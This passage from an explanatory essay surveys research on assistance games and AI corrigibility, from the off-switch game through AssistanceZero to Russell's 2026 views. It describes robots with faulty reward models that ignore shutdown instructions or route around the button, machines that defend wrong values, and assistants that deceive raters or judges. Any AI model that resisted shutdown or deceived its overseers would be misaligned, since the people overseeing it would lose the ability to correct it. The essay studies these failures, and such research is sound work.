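Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, found a related problem in a game of 100 rounds. If the human responds to a proposed action with a shutdown instruction, the robot learns that this action is bad, but it may sit idle for a round and then propose another. They repaired this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "go ahead" or "shut down". If a rational human still chooses shutdown, the robot can infer that it has no better action to propose. They also considered games in which asking the human reduces utility. In the example above, a robot that is 80% sure should give up at most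 4 units of utility to ask a perfect human, and one that is 99% sure should give up at most 0.2.

The Arbital entry also considers a machine that believes it cannot learn the right goal by observation. Such a machine would have no reason to defer, because a machine defers only if it thinks human behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal from the behaviour.

The objection matters most when the machine settles on the wrong values, since nobody will need to shut down a machine that has learned what people really value. A machine that has settled on the wrong values will resist shutdown just as one with a fixed wrong goal would, so its earlier uncertainty doesn't keep the off switch working when people need it.

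### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

The blogger Scott Alexander explained this objection to a wider audience in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Alexander then relayed three objections from Russell and Yudkowsky's answers to them.

The first was about whether anyone knows how to build such a machine. Russell said that Alexander's doubts applied only to deep learning, and Yudkowsky agreed that people can train some systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments.

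Alexander had also written that learning preferences just moves the problem up a level, because somebody still has to write the rules for learning them. Russell compared this to finding the square root of a trillion-digit number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the answer. Yudkowsky accepted that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves, so it might help people build a machine that never needed stopping. But he said it didn't help with shutting a machine down, because a machine with a faulty rule would learn the wrong values and then defend them.

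Russell's third objection was that the machine would let people switch it off. He argued that it starts from a weak prior and converges gradually, and that while it can still learn more, it acts cautiously and asks permission. Staying on to observe is an action in the off-switch game. If the machine is using scarce resources or blocking the train tracks, it can't be certain that people will allow this, so it should ask. Russell saw no problem with the machine staying on if that is guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance.

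Russell's reply follows from the theorem if the machine's candidate utility functions include the true one and the machine reads human behaviour correctly. Yudkowsky was worried about machines that do not meet both conditions. Alexander saw the central disagreement as whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nothing would correct. Russell thought MIRI's example required an absurd prior, in which the machine is certain that people want a universe full of paperclips and unsure only of the colour. Yudkowsky thought that any learning rule anyone can currently state would end up far from human values, but neither he nor Russell proved his claim.

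Russell added that a small error might not matter. If the prior rules out the true utility function but includes one that is "0.1% different", people would still get 99.9% of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. This is true by definition, because he measured the difference by the benefit lost, but it doesn't establish that a learned function would be that close. A function that scored every outcome to within 0.1% of the full scale would come very close to that result, but one that left out a single thing people care about might not, because, as Russell pointed out in 2014, an optimiser often pushes the variables missing from its objective to extreme values.

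### Errors in the machine's model

Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) drops the assumption that the programmers described the possible rewards correctly. In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The human knows which and can advise the robot. But in 10% of cases, a programming error has reversed a sign, so the robot values the risky action at either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the robot takes the risky action whatever the human advises.

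The −50 outcome then occurs 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the human's expected payoff. She never gets more than 2 in the other cases, so the game has a negative value for her whatever she does. A shutdown instruction doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores that too. The robot is uncertain, as the theory requires, but the error is not among the possibilities it considers.

Carey then hard-wired the robot to obey the shutdown instruction, which made the human's expected result positive again, at 0.9. But the faulty robot still avoided the button if it could find a route around it. A large reward for shutting down made even the working robot switch itself off. Making the robot indifferent to shutdown worked if avoiding the button left the robot slightly worse off, but failed if it left the robot slightly better off.

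Milli and colleagues found a similar problem when a robot's model omitted some of the features that mattered to the human. The robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that obeyed blindly. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain them, and keeps obeying if the model can't.

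Carey replied that some errors would pass the test. A robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one may pass by predicting the human perfectly, yet still choose the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, it will always ignore the instruction to shut down. He wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system were badly wrong.

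### More assumptions behind the theorem

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell also co-wrote, drops this assumption. In its example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and her AI assistant knows whether its code is in the old or the new format. All four combinations are equally likely, and neither can tell the other what they know.

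| | Old code | New code |
|---|---:|---:|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant should sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing it does.

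Garber and colleagues also proved that an assistant loses nothing by always deferring to a person who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. This is a problem for the safety argument, because people worry most about shutting down machines that know far more than they do.

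A robot can also misread people by treating them as expert demonstrators. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot helping a person build one of two shapes out of blocks. The shape she wants requires her next block to go at the side, while the other shape allows it at the side or on top. A robot that treats her as an expert demonstrator considers a block at the side only twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the other. If it began more than two-thirds sure of the other shape, nothing she can do with that block will stop it from building the wrong one. A robot that expects her to teach can take the block at the side as a deliberate signal and correct itself at once. They prove that this works for a particular class of games.

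Neth's remaining objections concern how the robot reasons. The argument that information is never harmful assumes that the robot maximises expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may refuse free information because the information might be misleading. An agent that suspects it will update badly may also refuse, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general. Neth concludes that the strong assumptions needed for interesting proofs may not hold for real machines, and that little can be proved from weaker assumptions that cover more machines.

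### Whether a good assistant needs an off switch

The 2016 theorem and the counterexamples are both correct, and they don't conflict because they start from different assumptions. The open question is how serious the errors in a real machine's model would be, and nobody has proved anything about that.

Rohin Shah does not think a correctly specified assistant has to accept every shutdown. He argues that parents perfectly devoted to their toddler would not kill themselves if the toddler, in a rage, wished them dead. He also sees nothing wrong with a machine that ends up optimising a fixed reward, as long as the reward is the right one. A superintelligent assistant with billions of years ahead of it could reasonably spend a thousand years on a single question about human preferences if there were more than a one-in-a-million chance that the answer would double the value of everything it did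 afterwards.

But Shah says nobody knows how to specify such an assistant correctly, and he worries that the safety margins may be very narrow. A slightly wrong model of how people behave could produce a slightly wrong reward, which might still lead to catastrophe. If the assistant also resisted shutdown, people would have less chance to fix the mistake. Shah is not sure that small errors would be so dangerous, since there is a lot of evidence that people do not want to be killed.

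If the margins are that narrow, there is a strong case for making shutdown independent of what the machine learns about people, as Carey wanted. Nayebi takes a similar approach in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. His design has separate objectives for deferring to people and keeping the switch available, and ranks both strictly above the task. He proves that such an agent accepts correction in a single round of Garber and colleagues' game, where uncertainty about the human's preferences was not enough to ensure this.

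## Assistance games in the age of deep learning

Carey's shutdown module, Nayebi's ranked objectives and Russell's uncertain machine all need a designer who can write down what the machine is trying to do. Developers of today's leading AI systems do not write this down. They choose a neural network and a measure of success, and a training procedure adjusts the network until it scores well.

### What training selects

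Rohin Shah, a former student of Russell's, gives this as his main reason for not working on assistance games. He describes deep learning as a search through possible programs for one that performs well in training. The intelligence is in the program the search finds, so Russell's safety argument applies only if that program considers what people might want and narrows the possibilities by watching them. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs, and many programs would do the same things on those inputs, whether or not they reason about human wishes under uncertainty. Nobody knows how to specify which kind the search should return.

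An assistant that always asks before it deletes a file may do so because it is unsure whether the user still needs the file, or because asking before deletions scored well in training. The difference shows only in a new situation, such as cancelling someone's account, where an assistant that learned to ask only before deletions may have no reason to ask. Ng and Russell found the same ambiguity in 2000, but here the machine is the agent whose reward is hidden.

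Shah also points out that algorithms for assistance games rely on explicit probabilities over an enormous range of possible rewards. He expects human-level AI to arrive before there are good techniques for handling these. As things are, he calls assistance games "math poetry about what we want", but he would be much keener on them if AI progress were coming from explicit planning and search.

Russell answered, as Scott Alexander relayed in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that people can program. Developers might do this because it works better, or specifically to make the systems safer. His example was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. He called it an old-fashioned search-tree player because its networks suggest moves and evaluate positions, but a search that people wrote looks ahead through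 the possible games.

Yudkowsky accepted the example but doubted it would extend far enough. Nobody knows whether such training would still produce the intended goal in a generally intelligent system, especially one that builds other AIs. A programmer can also state the goal of chess exactly. A programmer can reward a machine for making a webcam image look a certain way, but can't yet give it a goal about the real paperclips in front of the camera. Yudkowsky added that people could point out the paperclips if the machine had no way to fool or smash them.

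### Learning first or learning throughout

Chatbot developers largely stopped writing reward functions by hand and turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is not an assistance game. In RLHF, people compare a model's outputs, and a second network learns to predict which ones they will prefer. Further training then pushes the model towards outputs that the second network scores highly. Shah gives Russell some credit for this change, because much of the early work on RLHF took place at Russell's centre, CHAI. But RLHF is structurally close to the older use of IRL to copy an expert's skill, because the system learns a reward and then optimises it as if it were correct.

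In an assistance game the machine learns while it acts, so it can put off a decision until it knows more. Suppose it is building a house for someone who is equally likely to want a flat roof or a pitched one. The walls are the same for either roof and are worth 10 points. The right roof adds 10 and the wrong one subtracts 10. If the machine finished learning without finding out about the roof, it must guess, and scores 10 on average. If it can still learn, it can put up the walls and then ask, which scores 19 if asking subtracts 1. A separate learning phase could have covered roofs, but only if somebody had realised beforehand that they would matter.

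Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, make two further criticisms of RLHF. RLHF rewards whatever the raters approve of, so a model can gain by deceiving them. It also usually trains the model to produce one highly rated reply at a time, which discourages it from asking a question that would help only later in the conversation. An assistance game doesn't reward deceiving the user, because the reward depends on what the user really wants, but somebody has to supply that true reward during training.

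### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell and Dragan, supplied it by using a task with an exact goal. In their version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The world has 1,100 positions, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, for more than 20,000 possible actions in all. Placing or removing a block correctly earns both players a point, and doing so incorrectly loses them one.

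There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The robot in the 2016 game could update the probability of each candidate, but no computer could do that for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. Laidlaw and colleagues' algorithm, AssistanceZero, trains a neural network to estimate which block belongs in each position, based on everything that has happened so far. If the network estimates a 70% chance that stone belongs in an empty spot, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. If the chance is below 50%, the move loses points on average, and the assistant would usually do better to wait or work elsewhere.

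The same network also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant and estimates how much reward is still to come. The assistant plans with Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaZero uses, which simulates many possible continuations and favours the actions that turn out well. AlphaZero knows the rules of chess and can tell who has won. The Minecraft assistant doesn't know what the person will do or which blocks are right, so each simulated step draws a human action from the network's predictions and estimates the reward as

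$$\hat R(h,a^H,a^R)=\sum_{\theta\in\Theta}R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)\,\hat p(\theta\mid h').$$

Here h is the history of the game so far, h′ is the history after the simulated step, and θ is the house. The formula averages the reward over all possible houses, weighting each by the probability the network assigns to it. Because these probabilities change as the simulated history grows, the search can also account for what the assistant would learn by waiting for the person's next move.

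After each batch of games, training adjusts the network's suggested actions towards the ones the search selected, and its other predictions towards the actual house, the human's actual moves and the reward earned.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. They tested each assistant with a simulated human on 1,000 episodes, using houses that were not in the training set.

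| Assistant | Goal completed | Built by the assistant | Human building actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 70.8% | – | 200 |
| Standard PPO | 71.6% | 0.0% | 203 |
| Best PPO variant | 74.1% | 7.2% | 191 |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 27.0% | 158 |

PPO has to learn both what the person wants and how to help from the same noisy reward, which depends partly on the human's moves. Early in training, most of the blocks it places are wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The best variant got extra guidance towards correct blocks and was rewarded only for its own actions. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might get more reward by stopping the human from building so that it can do the work itself.

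AssistanceZero is the kind of hybrid that Russell described, but one result makes it a weaker answer to Shah. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched off the search after training and let the network choose actions directly, the assistant did just as well, completing 80.2% of the goal. The search is therefore needed only to train the network. With the search off, nothing forces the part of the network that picks actions to use the part that predicts the house, and a developer must again infer the program's reasoning from its behavior. Keeping the search running would at least leave a plan that people could inspect.

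### Simulated people and real ones

Training the assistant also required a realistic human model. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models with the recordings. Models that simply maximised reward were far too good, finishing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while people finished 25%. Models that only imitated people predicted individual actions well, but their small errors accumulated, and the best of them finished only 71% in 20 minutes, compared with 95% for people. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. Laidlaw and colleagues trained the final assistant with one that finished 26% in three minutes and 91% in 20.

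This works around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem without contradicting it. The modellers had given the people the blueprint, so they already knew the goal and only had to learn how people pursue it, but nobody has a comparable specification of what a person wants from life.

In the study with real participants, each person built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it under four conditions in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's 1.7 and the human's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, if it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the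 extra blocks, it removed the rest.

The imitator stood in for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of chatbot training before RLHF. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full RLHF because it is hard to apply to this task. Raters would have to judge single actions, and it is unclear whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. So the study shows that an assistance game can produce a better helper than imitation can, but not that it can produce a better one than RLHF.

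The study answers the objection that assistance games are too hard to compute outside toy problems, but it provides much less evidence about safety. The person knows exactly which house she wants, the scoring rule is correct, and the test houses come from the same collection as the training houses. The assistant has no off switch to interfere with and no way to gain power over the person. Being able to handle 10⁴⁰⁰ goals would not make Carey's robot with the reversed sign any less dangerous.

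Laidlaw and colleagues also describe how to apply the method to language models, though they have not tried it. The messages in a conversation would be the actions, and the hidden goal would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the user, and another, which could see the description, would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests, some of them hidden from the user, so that the assistant would gain by fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge. But it could gain by fooling the judge, and any mistakes in the judge's reading of the task would become part of the objective.

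### Guarantees and their limits

Two theory papers from July 2026 study games much simpler than Minecraft. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games that a robot can solve exactly with little computation. The robot first imagines a person who does the task as if she were alone, and a naive robot that interprets her actions on that assumption. It then imagines a person who chooses her action by anticipating how the naive robot will react, and it interprets the real person's action as if she had chosen it this way. In these games, a single action is then enough to reveal her goal, so more rounds of this reasoning would add nothing.

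This requires each goal to have its own distinguishable action, so there can't be more goals than actions. That works for two block shapes but not for 10⁴⁰⁰ Minecraft houses. The method may also go wrong if the person isn't trying to teach. In the block example, someone who wants the second shape can reasonably put her next block at the side, and a robot that treats this as a signal for the first shape would build the wrong thing. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that such a robot still gives people more control, because it responds more readily to what they do. That seems right if the person understands how the robot will interpret her actions, but doubtful otherwise.

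*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi et al., 2026), which Russell co-authored, studies a human and an assistant who learn to work together over many rounds. In each round the human has a preference that the assistant can't see. She acts, the assistant responds to her action, and both see the reward. Learning is difficult because they could coordinate in so many ways. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁰ × 5⁵ pairs of policies, or about 30 billion.

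Ananthakrishnan and colleagues used the fact that each response added to the assistant's repertoire helps less when the repertoire is already large. Efficient methods exist for problems with such diminishing returns. Over a long enough run, their algorithms achieve on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward of the best fixed pair of policies. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. This limit applies to the hardest cases, so an assistant may do much better on an ordinary task.

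The speed of learning depends on how much the players agree on beforehand. Leaving aside slower-growing factors, halving the average shortfall from the 63% mark takes 16 times as many rounds if they start with no agreement, and four times as many if they share a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant policies. The human, like the assistant, has to follow an algorithm, and she can change her policy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. But nobody can program the human, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted in 2016.

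The assistant also has an advantage over the robot in the 2016 game because it sees the reward after every round. The guarantee holds only if the human's preferences, which may change from round to round, do not depend on what happened in earlier rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved that without this condition, there are basic limits to what an assistant can learn. The condition fails if a person's tastes change because of what her assistant does.

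### How much of the field works on this

In an online discussion around 2023, one critic wrote that Russell's agenda was "widely seen as mostly irrelevant to modern deep learning", citing Shah and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. A reader replied that neither link supported the claim, and that Shah's page described a paper that had applied deep reinforcement learning to an assistance game. Shah agreed that the claim misrepresented him. Turner, when asked, said he did think the agenda was mostly irrelevant, "with moderate confidence". Only one of the two researchers cited therefore held the view, which is weak evidence that it was widely held.

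Shah separates the question of what an AI system should do, which assistance games address, from the question of how to make it do that, which deep learning addresses. He therefore sees no conflict in using deep learning to solve an assistance game, and has co-written a paper that does so. He considers the second question more pressing and is mildly against putting more work into assistance games. He also thinks that today's chatbots look a lot like the assistants Russell had called for, but doubts that the research on assistance games had much to do with it.

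Assistance games were a minority interest even at CHAI. Lawrence Chan, then a doctoral student there with Russell as one of his advisers, estimated in 2022 that fewer than half of its people focused on the dangers of advanced AI, and that perhaps a quarter of those worked on assistance games. Chan did not work on them himself, and he shared Shah's doubts about the probabilities and the narrow safety margins. According to Chan, another student's informal survey found that two-thirds of respondents sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell in the 2022 debate.

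The research has continued on a small scale. Dragan and Russell, who wrote the 2016 paper with two others, worked on AssistanceZero, and the July 2026 papers came from Berkeley and Princeton. The framework can now be combined with deep learning and has produced a useful assistant, so "mostly irrelevant" is too strong. But neither AssistanceZero nor the two theory papers involved training a language model, and Shah's objection to relying on the approach for safety still stands.

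### Russell's position in 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), a fuller account of the interview, reports that he regrets introducing the term "value alignment" in 2014. He thinks it leads people to believe that the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what humans want, which he considers unattainable. He also rejected the idea that developers can align a system once and then leave it to run by itself.

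This changes the vocabulary more than the view, since Russell already said in 2019 that nobody could build the right objective into a machine. But if perfect alignment is impossible, safety depends on how a machine behaves when its model of what people want is incomplete or wrong. Assistance games work well when the model is incomplete, but much less well when it is wrong.

Russell now looks to government regulation as well as machine design for safety, and may always have done so. In the same interview he criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development. He wanted governments to certify models before they go on sale, as they do with passenger aircraft.

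Russell still believed that AI systems should remain uncertain about their goals, as he told the Estonian broadcaster ERR in November, according to Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026). He added that when they lack information, they should put humanity's interests ahead of an individual user's. This rule is unnecessary in the 2016 game, which has only one human.

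He also called for a universal way to shut down AI agents, which he said would be hard to build but necessary. It would use a cryptographic code that a dangerous model could not decipher, disable or escape by copying itself. This could also cover the many systems not designed as assistance games because, unlike the off-switch argument of 2016, it would not depend on the machine having a reason to accept shutdown.
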